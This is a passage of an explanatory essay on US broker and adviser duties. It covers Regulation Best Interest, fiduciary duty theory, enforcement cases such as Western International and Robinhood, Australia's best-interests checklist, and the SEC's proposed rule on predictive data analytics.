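The difference is clearest when two funds cost the client the same and fit equally well, but one pays the broker more. The critics' wording would bar the broker from considering the extra pay. Under the SEC's wording, the broker could arguably chothe better-paying fund because the client is no worse off, provided that the firm had disclosed and mitigated the conflict.

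The SEC objected that courts or firms might read "without regard to" as requiring advice free of all conflicts, which would rule out commissions. It conceded that Congress had not meant this, since section 913 says that commissions alone do not violate the standard. But the Labor Department had used the same phrase in its 2016 rule, and the SEC worried that adopting it would also bring in ERISA's stricter approach to conflicts. It insisted that its own wording was no weaker and matched the duty of loyalty that advisers owe. The argument about legal risk is reasonable, but the two wordings still differ in the case of the two equally good funds.

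The 2018 proposal would also have made a recommendation a violation if the broker's self-interest "predominantly motivated" it. The SEC withdrew that language after consumer groups and firms objected, partly because it would have required examining the broker's motives. A broker can therefore comply by giving good advice for selfish reasons, or violate the rule despite meaning well.

Under Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, clients cannot waive Reg BI and brokers cannot contract out of it. Clients can't waive an adviser's fiduciary duty either, although they can agree with the adviser on the scope of the work. If a broker recommends the tripling fund to the 68-year-old, a signed letter accepting all the risk would not make the recommendation lawful. The client can still ignore the broker's advice, and the broker does not have to refuse an order that contradicts it.

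### Critics, and a challenge in court

Some commenters called the proposal "suitability-plus". The Consumer Federation of America complained that the SEC had not explained how the new standard differed from the old one, or even whether it was an improvement. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, thought the proposal was meant to codify existing protections rather than strengthen them.

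SEC commissioner Robert Jackson voted against the final rule for a related reason. He objected that it did not require Wall Street to put investors' interests first, and that in several respects it had "lowered the bar" from the proposal (Jackson, 2019). He made the same objection to the SEC's guidance for investment advisers.

The SEC replied that earlier interpretations had required recommendations to be "consistent with" the client's best interests, while Reg BI requires them to be in the client's best interest. On its own, this difference seems small. The specific changes are better evidence for the SEC's position, and FINRA had described some of them as improvements in a letter to three senators. The requirements to mitigate brokers' incentives and end certain sales contests address causes of bad advice that the suitability rule did not. Still, many firm-level conflicts, such as earning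 more from the firm's own funds, can continue if the firm discloses them and the advice meets the care obligation.

Opponents in Congress tried to block the rule through a spending bill, but the final law of December 2019 left out their restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Seven states, the District of Columbia and XY Planning Network, an organization of fee-only financial planners, challenged the rule in court, arguing that the SEC could not use subsection (f) to adopt a weaker standard than the one Congress had described in subsection (g).

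The federal appeals court in New York rejected the challenge to Regulation Best Interest in *XY Planning Network v. SEC* in June 2020, days before brokers had to comply. It held that the states had not shown a concrete injury because their claim of lost tax revenue was too speculative. A planning firm that competed with brokers could sue, but it lost on the merits. The court reasoned that Congress had given the SEC two separate powers without requiring it to use either, and that the SEC had given adequate reasons for its choice. The court decided only that the rule was lawful and did not resolve the critics' policy argument.

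### Western International Securities

The SEC's first case over bad recommendations under Reg BI concerned L Bonds. These were high-risk, unrated bonds from GWG Holdings, a company that had built its business on buying life insurance policies from their owners. GWG warned that the bonds were hard to sell and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources.

Between July 2020 and April 2021, the broker Western International Securities sold $13.3 million of the bonds. The SEC (2022) charged the firm and five of its brokers that June, alleging that many of the buyers were on fixed incomes and had moderate risk tolerances. It alleged that the brokers breached the care obligation by not doing enough to understand the bonds, and by recommending them to at least seven clients without a reasonable basis for believing they were in those clients' best interest. It also alleged that Western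 breached the compliance obligation by having inadequate policies and procedures, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Files First Enforcement Action Alleging Violations of Best Interest Rule* (2022) explains.

The case settled in July 2024. Western agreed to a permanent injunction against further violations, a $160,000 penalty and the return of $34,468 in commissions and fees, according to the SEC (2024). Each of the five brokers agreed to pay a $12,500 penalty and give up their commissions on the sales. None of them admitted or denied the allegations, so the case did not produce a judgment on what "best interest" requires.

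The sums were small. InvestmentNews reported that Western had received about $187,000 in commissions and fees, and its brokers between $5,400 and $32,500 each. The firm paid roughly $196,000, only a little more than it had earned. That total includes about $2,000 in interest, a figure given in Stradley Ronon's *As Regulation Best Interest Enforcement Cases Accelerate, It's Time to Shift Strategy*.

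Western is also weak evidence that Reg BI demands much more than suitability did. A broker who doesn't understand a bond, or who sells it to people the issuer had warned against buying it, would have violated the old rule too. Reg BI did let the SEC bring such a case itself without proving fraud. A harder test of the new rule would be a case where a broker understood the product and sold it to a client it suited, but passed over a cheaper alternative.

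### What stricter duties do to products and returns

The best evidence on stricter duties comes from annuities, insurance contracts that people often buy for retirement. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) examines variable annuities, whose value depends on the funds inside them. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse contracts, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department put forward its first rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent, and insurers made relatively more low-expense ones available. Other changes in the market may have contributed to the fall. The rule never took full effect, so much of the response probably came from firms preparing for it.

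*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares states where courts hold all brokers to a fiduciary duty with states where they do not. It looks at annuity sales near state borders, where clients on either side should be fairly similar, and uses investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty everywhere, as a comparison group. It finds that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $750 a year on $300,000.

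Annuities often pay large commissions and have charges that buyers struggle to compare, so a stricter duty can correct a lot. The effect would probably be smaller for commission-free share trades. Both studies also examined fiduciary duties, which the SEC chose not to impose through Reg BI.

There is less evidence on Reg BI itself. Before the rule, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, found that few firms used tools to compare investments. NASAA (2021) then studied brokers in the first year after the rule took effect, covering 443 firms in 35 jurisdictions, according to InvestmentNews' *State regulators* (2021). Brokerages' offerings of complex, costly and risky products had risen by 11 percent, and 65 percent of brokerages were not discussing lower-cost or lower-risk products with clients when they made recommendations. The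 increase in risky products had no comparison group, so it may be unrelated to Reg BI. The failure to discuss alternatives is more informative, because firms were supposed to be weighing them by then.

The Insured Retirement Institute (2025), a trade group for companies that sell annuities and other retirement products, reports more favorable results. In its survey, 67 percent of firms said their work on alternatives had become substantially more robust, and the other 33 percent said somewhat more robust. Among firms with their own products, one in three paid brokers more for selling the firm's own annuities in 2015, and none did by 2022. This changed brokers' incentives, but the change began before Reg BI, and the Labor Department's first rule may have started it. The firms also rated their own work, and the percentages for robustness are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that very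 few firms answered those questions.

*Reg BI and Form CRS* lists failings that FINRA's examiners still find, including recommendations of complex or risky products that do not match the client's profile, and series of trades with high turnover and cost-to-equity ratios.

Stricter duties can also leave some people with no advice. In a 2017 survey by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, 53 percent of the 21 participating firms had eliminated or reduced access to brokerage advice because of the Labor Department's first rule. Of the firms whose clients lost service in this way, 63 percent had clients who moved to self-directed accounts rather than pay an ongoing fee. SIFMA had sued to overturn the rule, so it had a strong reason to publicize these effects. But if the pattern is real, some clients went from conflicted advice to accounts where nobody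 has to assess their purchases.

### The technology fund under Reg BI

Suppose again that the 68-year-old asks a broker about putting $300,000 into the tripling technology fund. Even before Reg BI, recommending it was very likely unsuitable, because the client cannot afford the possible loss. Under Reg BI, the broker must also consider what else would serve the client's purpose and how much it would cost.

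The answer depends on the client's purpose. If the client fears running out of money, a mixture of bonds and a broad share fund would meet the need with far less risk. If the client believes in technology companies, an ordinary index fund would provide a stake in them without the daily reset. If the ordinary fund charges 0.1 percent a year and the tripling fund 0.9 percent, the annual fees on $300,000 would be $300 and $2,700. The reset could cost this client much more, about $34,500 in the earlier example of fifty 2 percent falls and recoveries.

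The client might reply that an ordinary fund offers too little exposure, since $300,000 in the tripling fund moves like $900,000 in the index on its first day. But the broker would then have to justify giving a retiree an exposure larger than their entire $500,000 in savings.

In this example, the broker's own interest may hardly matter, because a broker who charges no commission on exchange-traded funds earns about the same from the tripling fund as from the ordinary one. If the firm also sold a complex note linked to technology shares, with a 3 percent commission ($9,000 on $300,000), the broker would have to disclose the commission and compare the note with the cheaper funds, and the firm would have to reduce the broker's incentive to sell it. Reg BI protects this client much more against the note, which the broker has a reason to push, than against the fund, which was the client's own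 idea.

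## Fiduciary duty and the client's own goals

An investment adviser who manages the 68-year-old's savings can't leave the decision about the tripling fund entirely to the client, though a broker often can. A broker's best-interest duty applies to each recommendation, while an adviser's fiduciary duty lasts as long as the relationship. Courts and the SEC have defined the fiduciary duty over decades and enforce it through the Investment Advisers Act's ban on fraud.

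### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm published a monthly investment report for about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960 it bought shares shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. Each time the price rose within days, and the firm sold at a profit without telling its subscribers, a practice traders call "scalping".

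The SEC asked for an injunction requiring the firm to disclose the practice. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that the clients had lost money. The firm maintained that its advice was honest.

The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress had recognized advisers as fiduciaries and that courts had long required fiduciaries to disclose all material facts. An adviser who profits from a brief jump in price may pick shares for the jump rather than for the client's long-run gain, perhaps without realizing it. Clients can weigh that risk only if they know about it. The SEC therefore did not have to prove intent or injury. The Court found that Congress had wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose" such conflicts, and Reg BI's definition of a conflict of interest draws on the same passage.

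The case was about loyalty, and the SEC sought only disclosure. The decision gives much less guidance on whether an adviser's advice must be good. The SEC bases that duty of care largely on agency law and its own earlier statements, and at least one law firm questioned whether those sources were enough to support it.

### Care, loyalty and time

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes an adviser's fiduciary duty as a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of loyalty, advisers must not place their own interests ahead of the client's. They must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Consent keeps the conflict itself from violating the duty of loyalty, but it doesn't excuse bad advice.

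The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, seek best execution when choosing brokers for the client's trades, and provide advice and monitoring throughout the relationship. For a retail client, the adviser must ask about finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals, and reasonably believe that the advice serves the client, given those goals. The SEC expects advisers to consider whether the client is both able and willing to bear the risk.

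Much of this resembles Reg BI's care obligation, which the SEC modeled partly on fiduciary principles. The larger difference is how long the duty lasts. An adviser who gives continuing advice generally has to update the client's profile, for instance after learning that the client has retired or divorced. An adviser paid a continuing fee based on the client's assets also has a relatively extensive duty to monitor the account, even when there are no trades. An adviser who sells one financial plan for a one-time fee usually has no such duty. The adviser and client can also agree on quarterly or monthly reviews. The same rules cover automated "robo-advisers".

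Suppose the client put $300,000 into the technology fund in July 2026 on a professional's recommendation, and the fund fell 44 percent by late November. If the professional was a broker, they would have had no duty to call the client in October unless they had agreed to monitor the account. If they had agreed to quarterly reviews, Reg BI would apply to each one, because the SEC treats silence after an agreed review as an implicit recommendation to hold. An adviser charging 1 percent a year, or $5,000 on the client's $500,000, would have had to monitor the investment throughout.

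The SEC is even stricter about leveraged funds, warning that they may not be in a retail client's best interest without "an identified, short-term, client-specific trading objective". An adviser who puts a client into one must monitor it daily.

### Adopting the client's ends

The SEC explains what a fiduciary does by quoting the law professor Arthur Laby, who wrote that a fiduciary must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". The principal is the person the fiduciary acts for.

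Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, argues against scholars who see fiduciary duties as default contract terms. They think the law supplies the terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining were free, and that the parties may agree to different ones. Laby objects that some fiduciary duties are not negotiable. The contract theory also has trouble explaining who is a fiduciary. It is as hard to write a complete contract with an auditor or a stockbroker as with a lawyer or an adviser, but of these, only lawyers and advisers are generally fiduciaries. Laby argues that this is because lawyers and advisers adopt the client's purposes as their own, while an auditor who did so would no longer be independent.

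The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty requires or forbids a definite act. For example, the duty not to make false promises is perfect. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an aim, such as the happiness of others, but leaves room to decide how to pursue it. A lawyer can therefore lose many cases without failing a client, and an adviser whose sensible portfolio loses money has not necessarily breached any duty.

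A fiduciary may decide how to pursue the client's goal but may not change the goal. Laby illustrates this with *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford said he withheld a special dividend to raise wages and lower prices. The Michigan Supreme Court held that directors may choose how to pursue profit for shareholders but may not replace that goal with another.

A fiduciary must likewise interpret a client's instructions in light of the purposes the fiduciary knows or should know about, and must not exploit gaps in the wording.

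No court can make an adviser care about a client's retirement. Laby admits that this is a puzzle. His partial answer is that courts can forbid self-dealing, require some positive effort, and ask how someone who had adopted the client's ends would have behaved.

His 2008 claim that a broker is not concerned with the client's ends is less accurate now. Since 2020, Reg BI has required brokers to judge each recommendation partly by the client's objectives, so the difference between brokers and fiduciaries now depends more on how long the duty lasts and how much the professional controls.

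The SEC also uses Laby's phrase differently from Laby, who means the client's own, subjective purposes. The SEC says that adopting them "means" serving the client's best interest, which sounds more like what is good for the client. The two coincide for most clients, but they can differ when a client makes an unwise request.

### A sensible goal and a plan that defeats it

Suppose the 68-year-old wants the savings to last. Withdrawing $25,000 a year from $500,000 takes 5 percent, and the client would feel safer at 4 percent. That would require savings of $625,000, so the client hopes that $300,000 in the tripling fund will gain $125,000, or about 42 percent. A loss of the same size, which the fund slightly exceeded between July and November 2026, would leave $375,000 and raise withdrawals to 6.7 percent.

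Laby's theory works well here. The client sets the goal, and the adviser's job is to choose the means. An adviser who had adopted the client's goal would point out that spending $5,000 less a year also brings withdrawals down to 4 percent, without a bet on technology shares. Recommending the fund because the client asked for it would put the client's request ahead of that goal.

Still, an adviser who needs the client's approval for each trade cannot quietly buy something else. Laby notes that a fiduciary may sometimes ignore a detail in an instruction if it inadvertently obstructs the principal's larger goal. But an order for $300,000 of a named fund, from a client who has heard the objections, is deliberate. The adviser should argue against the plan and try to get the client to change it. If the client refuses, the adviser may have to consider whether to keep managing the account.

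### A goal the adviser thinks foolish

Suppose a client speculates simply because they enjoy the excitement. Read literally, Laby's theory requires the adviser to adopt this goal too. Replacing it with a comfortable retirement would repeat Henry Ford's mistake of putting his own goals ahead of his shareholders'.

Laby allows one limit, which is that a lawyer must refuse to help a client break the law. Laby reconciles this with loyalty by arguing that breaking the law is never in the client's interests. But some clients want to break the law. If a client's interests can override that wish, it is hard to see why they could never override a wish to gamble.

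The SEC's version of the duty is more protective. Advice must suit the client, and the adviser has to consider whether the client can bear the risk, so a client's taste for speculation isn't enough to justify a risky recommendation. The SEC took the same view of brokers in the suitability cases.

The client probably has several goals, even if they mention only one. Someone who enjoys speculating usually also wants to be able to pay next year's bills. If a $15,000 position is exciting enough, the adviser can serve that goal without endangering the others. The adviser would still have to decide whether excitement counts as a "trading objective", which the SEC's interpretation doesn't settle, and then monitor the fund every day. A 1 percent annual fee on $15,000 would pay the adviser $150 a year for this work, or about 60 cents per trading day.

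Many advisers would sensibly decline. They could instead agree with the client to keep the $15,000 in a separate brokerage account outside the adviser's mandate. The SEC allows this arrangement if the adviser fully discloses the limits and the client gives informed consent. A client who wants to speculate with all $500,000 leaves much less room for compromise. An adviser who believes the plan would ruin the client should not recommend it and can refuse the work.

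### Goals that cannot all be met

A third client has $500,000 and wants to withdraw $25,000 a year, leave the full $500,000 to a grandchild, and take no risk. If safe bonds pay 4 percent, the savings would earn $20,000 in the first year, $5,000 less than the client withdraws. After twenty years, about $351,000 would be left, ignoring fees and inflation.

The client can't meet every goal in full. The client can spend $20,000 a year, leave the grandchild about $149,000 less, or accept some risk in the hope of earning 5 percent. Each choice serves one of the client's goals, so telling the adviser to adopt the client's ends doesn't identify the right choice. Laby's rule about interpreting instructions helps only if the client has said or done something to show which goal matters more.

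The adviser's job here is to do the arithmetic and ask the client to choose between the goals. The adviser shouldn't pick the bequest out of admiration for thrift or because a larger account pays a larger fee. Waiting also favors one of the goals, because the client's existing portfolio does. The client's answer may change if the client falls ill or the grandchild becomes rich, which is one reason to update the profile. Withdrawing makes sense only if the client refuses to choose and the adviser can't manage the money responsibly without an answer.

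### Whoever chooses the trade answers for it

An adviser usually proposes a trade and the client can refuse it, so a bad idea needs both people's approval. In a discretionary account, the adviser can trade without asking the client. Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, define a fiduciary by this kind of power, as someone who has discretion or authority over another person's interests and can therefore take advantage of that person.

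An adviser is a fiduciary with or without discretion over the account, but discretion makes the adviser responsible for more. If the technology fund is in a discretionary account, the adviser cannot defend the purchase by saying that the client agreed to it, and is also responsible for continuing to hold it. Because the client won't see a trade before it happens, the adviser has to understand the client's goals in advance. If a client has ticked both "preservation of capital" and "speculation", the adviser must raise the contradiction before trading, whereas in a non-discretionary account the client can resolve it when a broker calls with a proposal.

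Unlimited discretion brings a broker under the Advisers Act too. In a companion interpretation, the SEC (2019) lists narrower powers that a broker may normally hold without becoming an adviser. They include:

- trading on isolated occasions while the client is briefly unavailable
- moving cash between money market funds
- selling securities to meet a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral
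- buying a bond with a credit rating and maturity the client has specified
- buying or selling a type of security within specific parameters set by the client

In each case, the client has made the main decision or the broker's authority is brief. The SEC once accepted discretion lasting up to "a few months" while a client was away, but dropped this allowance because discretion for that long could suggest a mainly advisory relationship.

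According to Laby, courts have imposed similar duties on brokers who lacked formal authority but effectively controlled the account because the client was so dependent or inexperienced. A client who approves every trade without understanding any of them does little to check the broker.

### Australia's checklist

Australia tried to make the duty more definite by listing steps. Section 961B of its Corporations Act, added in 2012, requires anyone giving personal financial advice to a retail client to act in the client's best interests in relation to that advice. Because the duty is tied to the advice, it is closer to Reg BI than to the American adviser's duty, which covers the whole relationship.

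The section also contains a "safe harbour", a set of steps that satisfies the duty if the provider can prove having taken all of them:

1. Identify the objectives, finances and needs that the client has disclosed.
2. Identify what advice the client is seeking and which circumstances are relevant to it.
3. Make reasonable inquiries if the information seems incomplete or inaccurate.
4. Decline to advise without the necessary expertise.
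5. Where a product recommendation is reasonable, investigate products that might meet the client's needs.
6. Base all judgments on the client's relevant circumstances.
7. Take any other step that would reasonably count as being in the client's best interests.

Critics complained that advisers came to treat the list as a form to complete, documenting each step instead of asking whether the advice would leave the client better off. The seventh step was meant to prevent this, but it is as open-ended as the duty itself, so it undermines the certainty a checklist should provide. An adviser could record the 68-year-old's wish for technology shares, research several leveraged funds and document it all. Only the more open-ended steps would require the adviser to ask whether a retiree should own such a fund at all.

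In 2019 a royal commission on misconduct in banking and finance recommended repealing the safe harbour checklist unless a review found a clear justification for keeping it. In December 2022 the government's Quality of Advice Review proposed that professional advisers instead owe a true fiduciary duty with no safe harbour, and in 2023 the government agreed to remove the checklist. The first package of reforms became law in July 2024 but left the checklist in place. Draft legislation from March 2025 dealt with advice records and pension funds, and the government left the best-interests duty for a later bill. The checklist was still law then, but later amendments to the Act may have changed it.

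## Telling a recommendation from a client's own order

A broker's duty to the 68-year-old who buys the tripling technology fund depends mainly on whether the broker recommended it. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and decides each case on its facts and circumstances. The SEC interprets the word the same way under Reg BI, according to its staff's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020).

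### The call to action

The most detailed guidance dates from the early years of online brokerage, when people disagreed about whether the suitability rule should apply online. In 2001, NASD Regulation, the regulatory arm of FINRA's predecessor, confirmed in *Notice to Members 01-23* that the rule covers every recommendation, whether a broker makes it by telephone or in a pop-up window.

A communication is a recommendation if a reasonable person would view it as a "call to action", meaning a suggestion to make a trade. This depends on the message's content, context and presentation, not on what the broker privately intended. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one client or a chosen group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. NASAA (2001) summarized the question as whether a message is largely neutral information or a more targeted call to action.

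A message tailored to a client is a recommendation only if it also urges the client to act. For example, a broker who tells a client that a bond in their account matures on Friday hasn't made a recommendation, because the message doesn't urge the client to do anything. An email urging all of a firm's customers to buy technology shares from a list is a recommendation, even though everyone receives the same text.

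Small changes can turn information into a recommendation, as examples adapted from NASD Regulation show:

| Usually not a recommendation | Usually a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A research report the client requested | The same report with a message urging the client to act on it |
| A search tool that sorts a wide range of securities by the client's criteria | A tool that takes the client's goal, age and finances and lists securities to buy |
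| A price alert the client set up | An unrequested suggestion to buy a share, prompted by the client's online activity |
| A suggested mix of 60 percent shares, 20 percent bonds and 20 percent cash | The same mix followed by a list of securities to buy |

The search tool is on the left only if the firm doesn't program it to favor certain securities, such as those it trades for its own profit. The last pair shows that several harmless messages can add up to a recommendation. A firm must review unrequested messages the same way whether an employee or a computer program decides to send them.

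If a reasonable client would read a message as a recommendation, the firm cannot escape its duties by adding a disclaimer that it isn't one. But the firm can make general information clearer by explaining that the information doesn't take the client's finances into account.

### What counts as education

Firms need to be able to explain investing without assessing everyone who reads the explanation. FINRA's suitability rule therefore excludes:

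- general information, such as how diversification works or how shares and bonds have performed in the past
- descriptions of an employer's retirement plan and the investments it offers
- asset-allocation models, which suggest how to divide money among broad classes of investments
- interactive materials that combine these elements

An asset-allocation model must be based on generally accepted investment theory, and the firm must disclose the model's assumptions. None of the exclusions applies if the material, alone or in combination with other messages, recommends a particular security.

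FINRA tells firms to interpret the exclusions conservatively. A brochure that explains the risks and benefits of borrowing to invest is generally education, but advising a client to borrow is a recommendation even if the broker names no security. Telling a client to own some shares is usually too general to count as a recommendation, but advising them to invest in a particular market sector does count. Advising the 68-year-old to buy technology shares would therefore be a recommendation even if the broker didn't mention a fund.

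An allocation model may suggest percentages for broad sectors, such as manufacturing or finance. The narrower the categories, the closer the suggestion comes to recommending particular securities. If a model gave 10 percent to "funds that triple the daily return of technology shares", so few funds would fit that the suggestion would be nearly the same as naming one.

FINRA's suitability rule no longer governs most advice to retail clients, but the SEC staff treats education similarly under Reg BI. A broker can tell a client how much they may contribute to a retirement account this year, or that tax law requires them to withdraw money, without making a recommendation. If the broker also suggests which securities to sell, that is a recommendation.

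### Advice that doesn't look like advice

Suppose the 68-year-old bought the technology fund without advice in July and calls a broker in November, after it has fallen 44 percent. If the broker says to hold it, that is a recommendation, even though the client places no order and the broker had no part in the purchase. FINRA treats explicit advice to hold as a call to action because a client can be expected to rely on it. It suggests that firms consider documenting such advice for leveraged funds and for overly concentrated positions, and this client's $300,000 position is both.

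Under FINRA's rule, a broker who says nothing about an investment has not recommended holding it. Under Reg BI, silence can count as a recommendation to hold if the broker has agreed to monitor the account. A call-center employee isn't making a recommendation by confirming that a client who changes account types may keep their investments at the firm, because the employee is only explaining what the firm allows.

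Advice to open an account can also be a recommendation. Suppose a broker who has argued against the fund suggests that the 68-year-old open a self-directed account to buy it. According to the SEC staff, Reg BI covers this suggestion even if the firm doesn't plan to make recommendations in the new account. Otherwise, a firm could avoid its duties by advising clients to move to accounts where it gives no advice. The broker must reasonably believe that the account is in the client's best interest, which would be hard to argue when the broker knows what the client plans to buy.

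Reg BI also applies if a broker recommends the fund to an existing client who then buys it through another firm's app. The other firm would have no duty under Reg BI unless it also made a recommendation.

If a broker buys shares for a client without telling them, the trade counts as implicitly recommended, even though there is no message and so no call to action in the ordinary sense. The SEC held this in a 1999 opinion on the broker Rafael Pinchas, as FINRA notes, and had said the same in 1992 about trades that brokers make in discretionary accounts. This legal fiction is useful because without it, a broker could avoid the suitability duty by leaving the client out of the decision. It covers trades the broker makes, but generally not a failure to sell.

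### Three difficult conversations

A client calls to buy $10,000 of a chipmaker's shares, and the broker replies, "Good idea." The client chose the company and the amount and might have bought the shares anyway, so the broker has some basis for calling the order unsolicited. But the reply is about this client's specific purchase, and a reasonable client could take it as encouragement to go ahead. FINRA treats telling a client to keep an investment as a call to action, so telling them to go through with a purchase probably is one too.

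The guidance doesn't cover this exact reply, but the timing could matter. "Good idea" is more likely to be a recommendation if the client is still deciding. If the client has already given a firm order, "Great, I'll put that through" is probably just politeness.

In another conversation, the 68-year-old has decided to buy $50,000 of gold coins and asks the broker what to sell to pay for them. According to FINRA, the broker's duty covers the advice about which securities to sell, but not the client's decision to buy the coins, which aren't securities. The broker would therefore be responsible for suggesting the sale of a bond fund meant to cover the next two years of withdrawals. If the broker had recommended selling securities to buy the coins, the duty would cover the combined strategy.

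A third client asks for "something with more upside" but hasn't chosen an investment. A broker who responds by naming the technology fund has recommended it. A tool that takes a client's goal and lists securities to buy has also made a recommendation. Clients often ask for recommendations, so this client's request doesn't make the order unsolicited.

The broker could instead offer education, such as explaining that shares have historically returned more than bonds but with larger losses, or show the client how to search thousands of funds. If the client sets the search criteria and picks the technology fund from the results, the order is the client's own. It would be much harder to argue that the order was the client's own if the broker had first narrowed the list to three funds.

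### Orders marked "unsolicited"

Brokers commonly mark each order as solicited or unsolicited. In 1996 the NASD told firms to review trades in low-priced, speculative securities carefully, "whether solicited or unsolicited". It later clarified that the suitability rule doesn't apply when a firm acts "solely as an order-taker". Brokers therefore have a reason to mark an order as unsolicited even when they recommended it. The false label can make it look as though no duty applied, and it may also keep the order out of the firm's review of its brokers' recommendations.

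Proving that a broker made a recommendation can be difficult, especially if the only witnesses are the broker and the client. In a 1994 case against the broker Thomas Warren, the SEC rejected the suitability claims because there was no evidence that Warren had recommended the trades.

The evidence was much stronger against James Chase, a broker who moved a student's entire account into one start-up and later admitted recommending the purchases, which had been marked as unsolicited. Even without his admission, the label was implausible, because it would mean that a 24-year-old with no investment experience had found an obscure company herself and decided to put everything she owned into it.

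Some incorrect labels are probably honest mistakes. When a client names a share and the broker says "good idea", the broker may still believe the order was unsolicited.

### Lists, alerts and rewards

An app can influence what clients buy without a broker saying anything. A list of popular shares draws attention to a few of the thousands available, an alert prompts clients to think about trading at a particular moment, and a reward makes trading more enjoyable. A firm that earns money from each order has a reason to use all three.

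The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) describes notifications that Robinhood's app sent to customers. One, sent after some customers put money into their accounts, read "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and linked to a list of the 100 most popular shares among Robinhood's customers. Another began "Choosing stocks is hard" and linked to a list of the shares whose prices were changing most. The tripling technology fund would qualify for a list like that more often than an ordinary index fund.

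Digital confetti fell after a customer's first trade. New customers "scratched off" a digital lottery ticket to reveal a free share, and customers on the waiting list for a debit card could move up by tapping a picture of the card up to 1,000 times a day.

About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, and the median account held about $240. Massachusetts's complaint identified at least 25 customers with no reported experience who made 15 or more trades a day. Together they made 125,790 trades, an average of about 5,000 each. But Robinhood had roughly 487,000 accounts in the state, so trading this heavily was rare. The figures don't show how often these customers would have traded without the prompts.

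Under the 2001 guidance, a general list of popular shares is probably not a recommendation, because it uses an objective measure and shows everyone the same results. The notifications are harder to classify. Robinhood sent them unrequested to customers who had just deposited money, and they encouraged those customers to choose shares from a list. But they didn't name a particular share, and customers had many to choose from.

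### Massachusetts against Robinhood

In March 2020 Massachusetts adopted a rule that imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers when they advise retail clients. They must give advice "without regard to" anyone's interests except the client's, a phrase the SEC had rejected for Reg BI. William Galvin, the state official in charge of securities regulation, then brought a case against Robinhood under the new rule. He alleged that its lists and other prompts amounted to recommendations that ignored customers' best interests. Robinhood replied that it was a self-directed broker and made no recommendations.

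Robinhood also sued to overturn the rule. A trial judge sided with the company in March 2022, but the state's highest court reinstated the rule on 25 August 2023, according to the law firm Barclay Damon. The court held in *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* that state law gave Galvin broad authority to define "unethical or dishonest" conduct by brokers. It also held that Reg BI sets a minimum standard, so states may impose a stricter one. The court did not decide whether Robinhood's app made recommendations, because the legal questions before it didn't depend on the answer.

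The parties settled in January 2024, before anyone had ruled on that question. Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million, which also resolved an investigation into a 2021 data breach. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations about the app. The Massachusetts Securities Division based the settlement on general standards of commercial honor and on Robinhood's failure to supervise its features properly, not on the fiduciary rule. According to a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, the order contained no finding that the prompts had violated the rule or had a harmful effect on customers' behavior.

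In Massachusetts, the settlement still barred Robinhood from using confetti tied to trading frequency, features that mimic games of chance, and general notifications promoting its lists. It also required the company to label lists that were based on its customers' activity. Robinhood had already dropped many of these features, including the confetti in March 2021.

### The SEC's attempt to regulate prompts

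In July 2023, the SEC tried to avoid the question of what counts as a recommendation by proposing a rule on predictive data analytics, a term it used broadly for technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior. The vote was 3–2 along party lines, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade group.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed a rule that would have covered firms' interactions with investors, even those without a recommendation. If a firm's technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. For example, if a broker's app learned to send alerts that increased the broker's trading revenue at customers' expense, the broker would have had to change the app.

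Disclosure would not have been enough. The SEC argued that these systems were too complex and changed too quickly for investors to understand disclosures about them, and that an app could spread a conflict to many customers at once. It suggested that firms could use A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system that differ in one respect, to measure how much a conflict affected investors.

Some of the SEC's evidence of harm came from public comments. One game designer wrote that friends who used trading apps talked "more like gamblers than actual investors". These comments show that some users were worried, but people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample. The SEC also cited its 2022 case against Charles Schwab, which allegedly advertised no-fee automated portfolios while holding part of clients' money in cash that earned revenue for an affiliate. That case concerned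 a failure to disclose the conflict, so it is weaker evidence that disclosure doesn't work.

Peirce (2023), one of the dissenting commissioners, objected in *Through the Looking Glass* that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. She thought small firms would abandon useful tools rather than test them for every possible conflict. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would initially need 350 hours of work, which she found hard to reconcile with the detailed procedures the agency proposed.

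Peirce also accused the SEC of assuming that investors couldn't think for themselves and asked whether the rule was a "backdoor attempt" to expand Reg BI. In a letter published by Rep. Wagner's office, members of Congress similarly objected that the rule would apply even to firms that gave no personalized advice.

The criticism of the definition was strong, because a rule about manipulative apps has little reason to cover spreadsheets. Peirce's argument that existing duties were enough is less convincing, because Reg BI addresses conflicts only when there is a recommendation, and the SEC was concerned about prompts that might influence investors without being recommendations.

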